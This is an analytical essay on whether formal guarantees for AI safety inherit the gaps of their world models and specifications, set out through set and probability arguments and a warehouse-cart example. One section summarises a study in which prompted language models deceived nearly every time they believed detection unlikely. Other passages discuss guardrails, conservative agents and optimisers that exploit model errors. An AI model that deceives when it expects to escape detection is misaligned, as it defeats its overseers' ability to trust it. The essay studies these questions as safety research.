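# Whether formal AI safety guarantees inherit the coverage gaps of their specifications

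## The logical argument that a proof inherits the gaps of its premises

Advocates of provable safety want mathematical proof that a powerful AI system will behave acceptably, because no set of tests can cover every situation it may meet. Such a proof gives a formal guarantee, which is a conditional statement. If the system's surroundings behave as the world model describes, then the system meets its specification. The world model is a mathematical account of how the world responds to what the system does, and the specification is a precise statement of which outcomes count as acceptable. Critics of provable safety first challenge the assumption that the surroundings behave as the model describes, and then challenge the specification.

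### The argument in sets

Call a complete record of what a system and its surroundings do over some period a history. Let R be the set of histories that can really happen while the system runs, and M the set that the world model allows. Let P be the histories that the specification permits, and A the ones that people would accept if they saw them in full. A proof shows that M lies inside P. Safety in the ordinary sense means that R lies inside A, and getting there takes two more links:

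R ⊆ M, M ⊆ P and P ⊆ A, so R ⊆ A.

The verifier, the procedure that checks the system, covers only the middle link. The other two links connect the mathematics to a real building and to what people care about, and no computation on M and P can show whether they hold.

Suppose a warehouse cart is proved never to hit anyone, on the premise that people move no faster than some speed v. The engineers set v below 5 m/s, and someone sprints down a cross-aisle at 5 m/s. If the cart needs t seconds to stop, the runner covers up to (5 − v)t metres more than the proof allowed for, which can be enough for a collision. This history is in R but outside M, so it is a model gap. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the runner exceeded v.

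On another day the cart correctly stops for a pedestrian, but it comes to rest across a fire exit. The alarm goes off and people can't get out. The cart has hit nobody, so this history is in both M and P, but it is well outside A, which makes it a specification gap. Tightening the rule makes this worse, since standing still is the surest way to hit nobody. The engineers also can't add "don't block exits" if their world model contains no exits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), the position paper that defined this family of approaches, acknowledges that the model must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. Repairing a specification gap therefore often means first building a bigger model, which creates more opportunities for error.

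The two outer links are sufficient for safety but not necessary, since the runner may miss the cart, and the exit may be blocked on a day without a fire. A valid proof strictly implies only that every harmful history is either outside M or inside P but outside A. Harm can still come from these gaps, but it won't necessarily.

Advocates don't deny this. Under the definition in Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. Whoever builds the model is responsible for meeting this condition, R ⊆ M, which the verifier does not establish.

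### Forty years of the same objection

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues from this case that computers act in the world through models, and that every model must leave things out to be usable. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world. Even if someone had written a formal specification for the 1960 system and proved the program correct, there is no reason to think that either step would have revealed the need to account for the moon.

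Smith also gave an example of a specification gap. A programmer specifies a program that takes a number and returns two numbers whose product is that number. The program is proved correct, but when given 14, it returns 1 and 14 instead of the 2 and 7 the programmer wanted. If the specification is changed to forbid the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Both versions meet their specifications without doing what the programmer wanted. Smith concluded that a so-called proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions are compatible, and that computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency".

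Before Smith, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs would never play the part that proofs play in mathematics, partly because real programs keep changing and real specifications are complex. James Fetzer (1988) went beyond this practical objection in *Program verification*. He argued that algorithms are suitable for deductive proof because they are logical structures, but that programs are only causal models of those structures and so are not suitable. He held that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

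Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, gives a quick answer to the strong claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof exists, so verification is possible. This refutes the claim, but a specification that every program satisfies gives a completely vacuous guarantee, so the refutation doesn't answer Smith's complaint. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a more useful reply. Paulson points out that physicists also prove theorems about models, and that these theorems help land people on the moon. Paulson reads Fetzer's argument as succeeding only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing altogether, but grants that proof doesn't escape the problem of induction,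 because a model that fits today could fail tomorrow.

Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system is for, turned the philosophical point into a working method. In Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave's scheme, engineers must show that the specification and domain knowledge together entail the requirement. For the cart, the requirement is that nobody gets hit. The specification might be that the cart brakes whenever its scanner reports something within d metres. The domain knowledge is that people stay under speed v, the scanner detects them, and the floor is dry. The entailment can be valid even if the floor is wet, so someone has to check the floor itself.

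The historian's blog post by egdaylight groups Jackson with Smith and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and quotes Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, the outer links have been the weak ones in practice as well as in principle. However, the quotation gives only her expert judgement, without a count of accidents to support it.

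### The objection applied to AI

The argument takes mostly the same form when applied to AI, but with bigger examples. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, names Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay as one of the two most substantive critiques and quotes it at length. Dickson's central claim is that any guarantee will apply to severely simplified representations of the world, never to the world itself. In Dickson's example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a formal guarantee that the onboard software was free of internal design errors, but none covering the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer.

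Dickson adds that even with perfect dynamical laws, a prover needs initial conditions, a problem Smith hadn't stressed. These are data about the state the world starts in, and nobody can collect them in anything like full detail for a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. The answer also depends on facts about human cells, which engineers must infer conservatively from data.

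Ammann answers that complete initial conditions matter only for exact predictions, and that a safety proof often needs only a bound, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees. This seems right, and it applies to the cart, whose proof doesn't depend on where each person is heading as long as nobody is within d metres. But the bound must still be true. If someone is crouching behind a pallet within d metres, the guarantee fails, just as it would if the model were missing a law of motion.

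Viruses are a harder test. Dickson holds that predicting virulence would take a molecular-level simulation of an entire body. Ammann proposes a much less demanding check, which compares every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none can, the virus can't infect. Ammann says the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and it is too hard for current capabilities. It does reduce what one has to model, but it adds a premise, that those pairings capture every route to infection, and a new specification, which narrows "harm" to "entry into a cell". Biologists would need to defend both before the proof is useful.

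Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this complaint concisely in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and does so as an insider, having maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches at random for inputs that break a stated property of a program. The talk separates properties, specifications, implementations and reality, and argues that each gap between one level and the next is a substantial difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds says that having a world model, a safety specification and a verifier doesn't remove the difficulty and "you've just moved it around a bit", because you still have to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why we think it would or wouldn't.

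Whether it helps to move a problem out of a proof depends on where the problem goes. The talk criticized a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should work only with a safety proof, which Hatfield-Dodds took to require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that they had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine makes nothing else. The board would then have to answer the biological question, which is better than leaving it to the machine because experts can read and amend the list.

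Narrowing the specification shrinks the model gap but can also widen the specification gap, as Smith saw. Designers who can't model human operators tend to specify the system relative to whatever the operators do. They then end up proving facts about internal actions, such as that a line rises by three volts, when they wanted to prove that missiles launch only if an attack is real.

### Adding up the chances of failure

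The set argument gives no sizes. Probabilities do, at least in outline. Pick a period, say one cart's working day, and ask how a harmful day can come about. Perhaps the chain of proof contained an error: a bug in the verifier, a fault in the compiler, a machine that doesn't match the one described. If the chain was sound, perhaps events left the model. If they stayed inside it, the cart either broke its specification, which the proof limits to some small probability, or kept to it and caused a harm that the specification allows. No other cases exist. Since the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances,

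chance of harm ≤ proved bound + chance of leaving the model + chance of a harmful but permitted outcome + chance of an error in the proof chain.

This holds whether or not the four causes are independent. If the world model itself contains probabilities, "leaving the model" has to include the case where those probabilities are wrong.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the proved bound is 10⁻⁹, the two gaps are 10⁻³ each, and the chance of an error in the proof chain is 10⁻⁶. The total is about 0.002, nearly all of it from the two gaps. Strengthening the proof a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², would lower the total by about one part in two million, while halving the chance of leaving the model would lower it by a quarter. If the other figures are right, quoting 10⁻⁹ as the cart's overall risk would understate it by a factor of about two million.

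The proof is still useful. Suppose that without it, the controller would have had a 0.05 chance per day of breaking its specification. The total daily risk would then have been about 0.052, and the proof would have cut it by a factor of 26. A proof is very good at removing one term from the total, but once that term is gone, more rigour on it reduces the risk by almost nothing.

At these gap sizes, the total guarantee is about as strong as one from a modest field trial. By a standard calculation, 1,500 harm-free days in the real warehouse give 95 per cent confidence that the daily chance of harm is below 0.002, provided the days are independent and future days resemble past ones. Ten carts could collect those days in five months. The trial covers all four terms at once and needs no world model. Supporting 10⁻⁹ in the same way would take about three billion harm-free days, which is impractical.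 Proof has its great advantage over testing at such low probabilities, but the gap terms tend to be much larger than those probabilities.

The error term poses its own problem in AI. Dickson, in a passage that Ammann quotes, asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, down to the transistors. Ammann proposes binding the proof certificate to the system with cryptographic authentication, but grants that one must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The hardware thus becomes part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but that the proof doesn't check.

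### A model that is wrong once in a million steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a very simple example of a formula for model error in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and we have grounds to believe that the chance of an error in the world model is at most ε for each step. If a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model, we should believe that the system will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

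For small ε this is close to e^(−εn), so it depends almost entirely on the product of ε and n. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the floor is 0.905 over 10⁵ steps and 0.368 over 10⁶. A cart controller that decides ten times a second takes 10⁵ steps in under three hours and 10⁶ in about 28. To keep the floor at 0.999 for 28 hours, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁹.

After a day, the floor is 0.368 and the guarantee is no longer very informative. That doesn't mean there is a 63 per cent chance of an accident, because the model can be wrong about things that don't matter, and most errors are probably of that sort.

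The formula also needs a slightly stronger premise than it seems to. It follows if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If ε is only the average chance of an error per step, the guaranteed chance of a run with no errors is 1 − εn, which is 0.9 at 10⁵ steps and zero at 10⁶. It reaches zero because the errors could be arranged so that exactly one always occurs somewhere in the million steps.

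No theorem about the model can supply ε, because ε measures the distance between the model and the world outside it. Somebody has to estimate it by comparing predictions with observations. Showing that ε is below 10⁻⁶ with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million error-free steps, or 83 hours of driving. That figure assumes the steps are independent draws from everything the cart will ever meet, which they aren't. Three million steps from quiet weekdays, for example, include no fire drill, which is when the runner appears. The estimate of ε therefore depends on the same kind of evidence that testing gives, and like a test result, it may not hold in conditions that haven't come up yet.

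The problem is worse if the system is a strong optimiser, because an error rate is defined over some set of situations and a planner chooses its situations. Suppose the model is wrong about one candidate plan in a million, and a planner scores ten million candidates drawn independently. The chance that the model is wrong about at least one of them is about 0.99995. If the error makes that plan look better than it is, the planner will tend to select it. So a model that is wrong about one plan in a million may still be wrong about nearly every plan that the system carries out. The footnote doesn't rule this out. For (1 − ε)ⁿ to hold, ε must hold for every action the system might choose, including the actions it would choose because the model is wrong about them.

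Dalrymple and colleagues make nearly the same argument against testing: an adversary could always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The argument is good, and it also applies to ε. Instead of relying on an average error rate, they propose using a model that lists everything that may happen, so that the proof covers every case and an optimiser can find no exception within the model. Whether anyone can build a conservative world model that is both sound and informative is a mathematical question.

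### How far the replies go

The most common reply is that the objection proves too much. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "fully general" because every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. For example, testing assumes that the inputs in the trial resemble the inputs in use. This reply is correct, and it refutes the view that proof should be rejected merely because it has premises.

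Making a proof's premises explicit doesn't show that they are as likely to hold as those of another method. Ammann makes the more careful claim that it isn't clear the approach needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones. That may be so, but it has to be argued case by case. Some premises also go unstated. The premise that people stay under speed v is written down, so a warehouse manager can check it with a stopwatch. But presumably nobody wrote down the premise that only a missile would return the kind of radar echo that the moon returned. One could find that premise in the model only by thinking to ask what was missing. Still, Smith, who objected to the word "correctness", thought that attempting a proof often reveals simple bugs, such as the one in the program that answers 1 and 14, because it forces people to spell out the model. Smith didn't expect it to reveal omissions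 like the moon. For simpler errors, the benefit is solid and comes before the proof is finished.

Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios assume an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such plans are possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This inference is shaky because a planner needs accurate predictions only along the path it means to follow, whereas a safety proof needs a true bound on every path the system could take. An auditor also needs predictions that can be read, and those buried in a neural network can't be.

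A commenter under Ammann's post, who works on guaranteed safe AI and says they mostly agree with Hatfield-Dodds's talk, offers a better defence. They argue that guarantees on each module and each connection between modules confine the remaining error to the gap between world and model or the gap between world and specification. The first and last terms of the sum then become negligible, leaving the other two. This is useful because the cause of a failure in an ordinary AI system could be anywhere in billions of parameters, whereas after a proof investigators have two places to look. But both gaps can still be enormous. The commenter also assumes that guaranteeing the modules and connections is straightforward engineering, which is left open in the last term of the sum.

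Omohundro, more combative in the same thread, argues that critics have the implication backwards. On this view, a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, though proof doesn't make safety easy, and powerful AI will find and exploit every vulnerability the system has. Omohundro also blames the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues for setting computer science back by decades. The argument is plausible for software facing a capable attacker, but too strong as a general claim about complex systems, since people accept most programs, as Smith observed, because they have proved reliable in use. Even if Omohundro is right that proof is necessary, the dispute is about whether it is sufficient. An attacker able to find every flaw in unproved code can presumably also find cases the specification omits, such as the runner and the fire exit.

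Dickson accuses advocates of believing that proofs can effectively guarantee failure rates of zero for AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé objected that the approach aims for a quantified bound on the probability of failure. Ammann links to that comment and calls the choice between total certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy. A proof might establish that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding some limit, or only that an estimate converges on a valid bound as computation grows.

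This is a fair correction of what the position paper says, but it does less to answer the gap argument, because changing "never" to "at most 1 per cent" alters only the first term of the sum. If a world model includes its own uncertainty, some of the second term moves into the first, where the verifier can handle it. This works only for errors to which somebody has already assigned a probability, and nobody had done that for the moon.

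The modest version is also hard to reconcile with the case for urgency. One sceptic in the thread, who says they were offered co-authorship of the position paper, complains that advocates retreat to well-understood closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but speak of rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when asked why it matters. The sceptic adds that these are often different advocates. Ammann does accept a limited scope, saying that the approach suits fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. Smith drew much the same distinction in 1985 between "systematic domains" and the rest, and counted warehouse inventories as systematic.

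### Whether the gap is as large as in testing

It follows logically that a gap remains, but not that the gap is as large as the one in testing. Critics sometimes infer the second claim from the first.

Let T be the histories that a test team has observed. If the team ran its tests in a simulator built on the same world model as the proof, then T is a finite sample of M, while the proof covers all of M. In this case, proof is clearly better than testing. The simulator leaves out the runner just as the proof does, and the testers may also have missed a software fault. Smith pointed out that simulations are defined in terms of models, so they can't be used to check how the model relates to the world. Much testing is of this kind.

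In field tests, T is a part of R, and some of it may lie outside M. The radar station's problem with the moon came to light when the station was switched on. A trial that happened to include a fire drill would reveal the runner, but no proof would. Conversely, Paulson compares testing software with test-driving a car that handles beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. No driver would find that fault, but a proof about the car's design might. Each method can find faults that the other misses, so one can't rank them without knowing the particular system.

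People who verify software professionally seem to have concluded that proved code still needs testing. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague, what is left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions have all been formally verified. Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, timing behaviour, and whether the programming interface is what its designers intended. The last of these is a test for a gap in the specification, and they run it on the verified code.

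## Mathematical results on conservative world models

Nora Ammann first answers the gap argument by arguing that a world model can omit detail as long as it includes every possibility. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes soundness (everything the model implies is true) from completeness (the model implies everything that is true). Safety needs only soundness. For example, the claim that people in a warehouse stay under 8 m/s can be true even though it doesn't predict anyone's route. In the set notation used earlier, engineers can secure R ⊆ M by making M big enough. Such a model, which includes everything that can really happen and possibly more, is called a sound over-approximation.

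However, the proof must then show that all of this larger M lies inside P. The controller has to handle every history added to M, so fewer controllers pass. If M grows large enough, the only controllers that pass do almost nothing, and the guarantee is vacuous.

Ammann illustrates abstraction with a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most humans. Ammann grants that the spring model has no certified error bound, so it is a good approximation rather than a sound over-approximation. The robot can still win if it misjudges an occasional bounce, but a proof based on the model no longer holds if even one real bounce falls outside it.

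### Possibilities without probabilities

The simplest conservative model is nondeterministic. For each state and action, it lists the possible next states without assigning them probabilities. The verifier starts from the set of states the system could be in now, replaces each state with all its possible successors, and repeats this until the end of the period. If any state along the way violates the specification, the proof fails, however improbable that state is.

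Suppose the warehouse cart drives at 2 m/s and needs one second to stop, including the delay between scans. In that time the cart travels at most 2 m, and a person moving at v m/s travels at most v metres, so the cart must brake whenever anyone is within v + 2 metres. If the model assumes people move at no more than 2 m/s, the threshold is 4 m and the proof does not apply to the runner from the cross-aisle. Raising the assumed maximum to 8 m/s extends the proof to the runner and increases the threshold to 10 m.

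In a busy aisle with people scattered at random, one every 5 m on average, the chance that nobody is within 4 m of the cart in either direction is e^(−8/5), or about 20 per cent. For 10 m, it is e^(−4), or under 2 per cent. Each extra metre per second of assumed speed cuts the cart's driving time by a third. At 8 m/s the cart essentially stands still, so the guarantee is sound but the cart is no safer than if it were parked.

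Conservative predictions also quickly become less informative as the period gets longer. If a person is assumed to move no faster than 8 m/s, they may be anywhere within 8 m after one second and anywhere within 80 m after ten, which could be most of the building. This is one reason to prove guarantees over short periods. Ammann defends such guarantees as useful, and quotes the position paper's proposal that a system should shut down or enter a safe mode if it hasn't passed a new verification by the end of each period.

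### Ranges of probabilities

A purely nondeterministic model assigns no probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-billion event from a daily one. Dalrymple and colleagues call for world models that handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. Several mathematical tools combine the two.

A Markov decision process describes a system by its states, the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An interval Markov decision process replaces each of those probabilities with a range. A robust Markov decision process is more general because it allows any set of probability distributions for each state and action. In both, the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome, as if an opponent chose the most damaging distribution in the set after seeing the policy.

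Suppose engineers know only that the chance of failure at each step lies in [0.001, 0.01]. The guaranteed chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. At the lowest failure rate, it would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. Someone who assumed that the rate is constant and that every value in the range is equally likely would calculate an average of about 0.60. The guarantee of 0.366 doesn't depend on which rates are likely, and it holds even if the rate changes within the range from one step to the next.

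Over ten steps, the same range gives a guarantee of 0.904, but over ten such periods in a row the guarantee falls back to 0.366. Verifying in ten-step periods therefore helps only if each new check uses fresh observations to narrow the range or the set of possible states.

The range must contain the true failure rate. If that rate is 0.02, the probability of survival is 0.133, not the guaranteed 0.366. Someone has to measure the upper end of the range, and putting it at 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, raise a stronger objection to robust planning, which assumes that the probabilities are roughly known everywhere. To learn them everywhere, the agent would have to visit every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. The objection has most force when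 the ranges come from the agent's own exploration. Engineers can sometimes get a range from physics, or from crash tests with dummies, without injuring anyone.

Ammann also names infra-Bayesian probability, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian spreads belief over hypotheses, each of which is a probability distribution over all possible observations. In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions. The agent finds the worst case within each set, then averages the results according to each set's weight. Suppose the range [0.001, 0.01] has weight 0.8 and the wider range [0.001, 0.05] has weight 0.2. The worst cases over 100 steps are 0.366 and 0.006, so the value is 0.8 × 0.366 + 0.2 × 0.006, or about 0.29.

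This approach is attractive because a hypothesis can be partial. For example, every second digit in a sequence might be zero while the others follow a pattern too complicated for any hypothesis to describe. A Bayesian who needs the full pattern has no true hypothesis, but "every second digit is zero, and the rest may be anything" is true and useful. A model of the warehouse can likewise limit people's speed and leave their intentions open. The designers therefore have less to get right, though at least one of the sets must still contain the truth. The agent must also assume the worst about whatever a partial hypothesis leaves open, so if the open part can cause a collision, the agent has to plan for one.

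### A variable that nobody listed

Widening the range of a variable in a world model does not add variables that the model omits. The cart's model contains only the people its scanner detects and a range for their speed, so a wider range does not protect someone crouching out of view behind a pallet. Raising the speed cap from 8 m/s to 80 m/s adds histories in which detected people move implausibly fast, but none in which the cart hits a person the scanner missed.

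The hard part is thinking of hidden people. Once an engineer has done so, the model can include them. It can allow a person to emerge from behind any pallet at up to 8 m/s, and the cart can pass pallets slowly enough to stop within a fifth of a second, in which time the person covers at most 1.6 m. The cart loses some speed but still works.

To protect the proof against variables they haven't thought of, the engineers would need a nondeterministic model that allows anything to happen at any moment, including a person appearing directly in front of the wheels. No moving cart could be proved safe under that model. The engineers therefore have to decide what to leave out if they want the cart to do anything, and they can be wrong about it. Sound over-approximation can deal with imprecision in a model, but it is much less effective when the model is incomplete.

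### Theorems that assume the truth is among the hypotheses

Bayesian methods can also make a machine conservative, by having it consider many theories and pay special attention to the alarming ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm on the committee is at least as high as the correct member's, whereas a majority vote could miss a real danger. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weighs each one by its posterior, which is its probability given the data.

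The first result covers observations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each theory has a posterior weight and gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. The bound is the harm probability from the theory with the highest product of the two. If that theory has weight w and harm probability h, and the true theory has w* and h*, then wh ≥ w*h*. With enough data, the true theory almost surely has the largest weight, so w* ≥ w and therefore h ≥ h*. The bound is then at least as high as the true probability of harm.

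This result concerns preventing unsafe acceptance, and it depends on two conditions. The true theory must be in the class with a prior weight above zero, an assumption known as realizability. The observations must also be independent, but those from a cart driving around a warehouse are not. The theorem establishes that some number of observations is enough but doesn't give that number, so an operator can't tell from the theorem whether the bound already holds.

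Bengio and colleagues also treat dependent data, where the bounds hold only with some probability, and a bound that holds with higher probability is generally looser. A standard argument about Bayesian updating shows how much the guarantee then depends on the prior. If the true theory is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that floor is 0.0005. A guardrail that considers every theory at or above the floor will therefore, with at least 95 per cent probability, always include the true one. But it may have to consider as many as 2,000 theories, and block an action if any of them predicts too much harm. As the prior weight shrinks, the floor drops and the guardrail has to consider increasingly far-fetched theories, and if the prior weight is zero, the argument provides no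 positive floor.

The true theory's prior weight could easily be tiny. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. Its prior favours short theories, so ten extra bits of description divide a theory's weight by 1,024. They present this as a safeguard, because a theory that concealed an agent with its own aims would need extra bits. But a true theory with a complicated exception is penalised in the same way. If it takes 100 bits more than the simplest rival, its prior weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller. Ordinary data will quickly overcome this difference if the exception shows up often, but if the exception is a rare hazard, there may be no data on it until an accident happens.

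### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter address the missing variable directly. Their idealised agent keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. They call the agent 95 per cent pessimistic when β = 0.95. Such an agent would hardly explore, so it lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own pessimistic estimate.

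"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a pessimistic agent's performance eventually at least matches its mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking for help falls to zero. It also proves that, for a suitable class of world models and any event in a broad range, designers can set the pessimism parameter β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes that event for the first time. They don't have to define the event in advance. For example, if a cart controlled by such an agent has never trapped anyone behind a fire exit, and the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, the cart probably never will, even if its designers never thought about exits.

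Cohen and Hutter's result is consistent with the claim that nobody can over-approximate a variable they haven't listed, because the class of models supplies the list. They assume that the true environment is in that class, and suggest making the assumption innocuous by using a class that contains, roughly, every random process whose probabilities a computer program can approximate. That class is so broad that it includes models with hidden people and blocked exits. But the agent can't in general compute a posterior over it, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this makes their approach intractable. They hope that workable approximations will keep the guarantees, but if an approximation uses a smaller class, the true environment may not be in it.

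The theorem covers only unprecedented events, so it doesn't rule out harmful events that have happened before. If the mentor once parked across the exit during an alarm, the guarantee no longer applies to that event. The pessimism that blocks new disasters also discourages harmless new actions. The models that the agent ignores have less than 1 − β of its belief between them, so the true model cannot be excluded if its weight is at least 1 − β. With the prior weight of 0.01 used above, β would have to be 0.9995 to ensure with 95 per cent probability that the true model is never excluded. An agent that pessimistic would presumably rely on its mentor for a long time.

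Theorists can apply the same caution to the meaning of the specification. In the Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. It would stop the cart from parking across the fire exit if "don't harm people" could plausibly include "don't trap people". It would also reject queries whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero.

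The guardrail is a design proposal and has no theorem behind it. It addresses the specification gap only for interpretations that the generator produces, and adding interpretations makes it block actions more often. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of violating each of 20 interpretations, and those chances are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of violating at least one, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would block it. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

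### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose that somebody steps out from behind a rack on 5 per cent of the cart's passes. The class contains only two theories, which put the rate at 0.1 per cent and 50 per cent, and they start with equal weight. At first the Bayesian guardrail uses the 50 per cent theory. But the 0.1 per cent theory fits the data better, and after about 20 passes, on average, the guardrail switches to it. The guardrail then understates the danger fifty-fold, and further data only increase the weight on the 0.1 per cent theory.

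Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is outside the class, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. The closest theory can underestimate harm, so the harm bound doesn't follow. It can also overestimate harm. If the true rate had been 30 per cent, the posterior would have concentrated on 50 per cent and the cart would have been too cautious.

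Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, work out when an agent that learns from its own actions gets stuck like this. Their agent chooses between honesty, which earns a reward of 10, and deception, which earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. If the chance of detection is θ, the average reward for deception is 100 − 200θ, so honesty is better once θ exceeds 0.45. The agent can only believe values of θ within a fixed interval. When it deceives, it learns from the outcomes, but if the true θ lies outside the interval, its belief stops at the nearest end.

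If the real risk of detection is above 0.45, the position of the agent's interval provably determines what it may do in the long run. Only deception persists if the whole interval lies below 0.45, and only honesty persists if the whole interval lies above it. For example, an agent confined to [0, 0.1] expects at least 80 from deceiving, even if it is certain to be detected and loses 100 every time. If the interval straddles 0.45, honesty is a stable outcome, but deception remains possible because an honest agent never gathers the evidence that would refute an optimistic belief.

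The theorem concerns an agent's behaviour rather than a verifier's verdict, but it bears on both kinds of error. If the agent's interval excludes the truth because it is too optimistic, the agent behaves unsafely and no evidence can correct it. The agent stays honest, however, when the interval is wrong because it is too pessimistic. Safety in this model therefore doesn't require realizability, as long as any error is on the pessimistic side. That supports Ammann's case for over-approximation, provided that the designers know which variable matters and which direction is safe. The drawback is that a pessimistic agent avoids the risky action even when the real risk is low enough to make it the better choice. Nothing valuable is lost if that action is deception, but the same caution could stop a cart from moving.

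A worst-case planner would also behave better than the agent in the theorem when the interval straddles the threshold. With an interval of [0.1, 0.6], deception yields −20 in the worst case, so the planner chooses honesty. With [0, 0.1], deception still yields 80 in the worst case, so the planner deceives. Robust planning therefore resolves indecision within the interval but doesn't correct an interval that is in the wrong place.

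Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on models from six families, using system prompts to induce each kind of belief. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived nearly 100 per cent of the time, even as the real chance of detection approached 1. Models with the pessimistic prompt almost never deceived, even when the real chance of detection was zero. These results fit the theorem but are fairly weak support for it, since a model that simply followed its prompt would do the same.

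They also argue that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has two deficiencies. The first is the model gap again: a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model class is wrong. The second is that a proof about a fixed policy and a fixed model doesn't establish how the system will change as it continues to learn. Repeating the verification at the end of each short period would partly address this, as long as the system doesn't learn in between. It would not help if the verifier learned its world model from data that the agent's actions had shaped.

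### Safe programs that no rulebook admits

Even a perfect model would not eliminate needless refusals. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run. One of the rules is that a program must never perform a certain operation. The gatekeeper has an exact statement of this rule, the full code and unlimited time. It uses a finite rulebook to decide which programs to allow, and every approval must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

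Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must omit some safe ones. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For example, a program might work on a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds a solution. That program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no general procedure can certify that. A gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching for long enough, but there are safe programs it can never clear.

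The safe programs that a sound rulebook fails to approve need not be long. For any such rulebook, one can write a program that searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never approves it, so the program never performs the forbidden operation and is safe. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking code.

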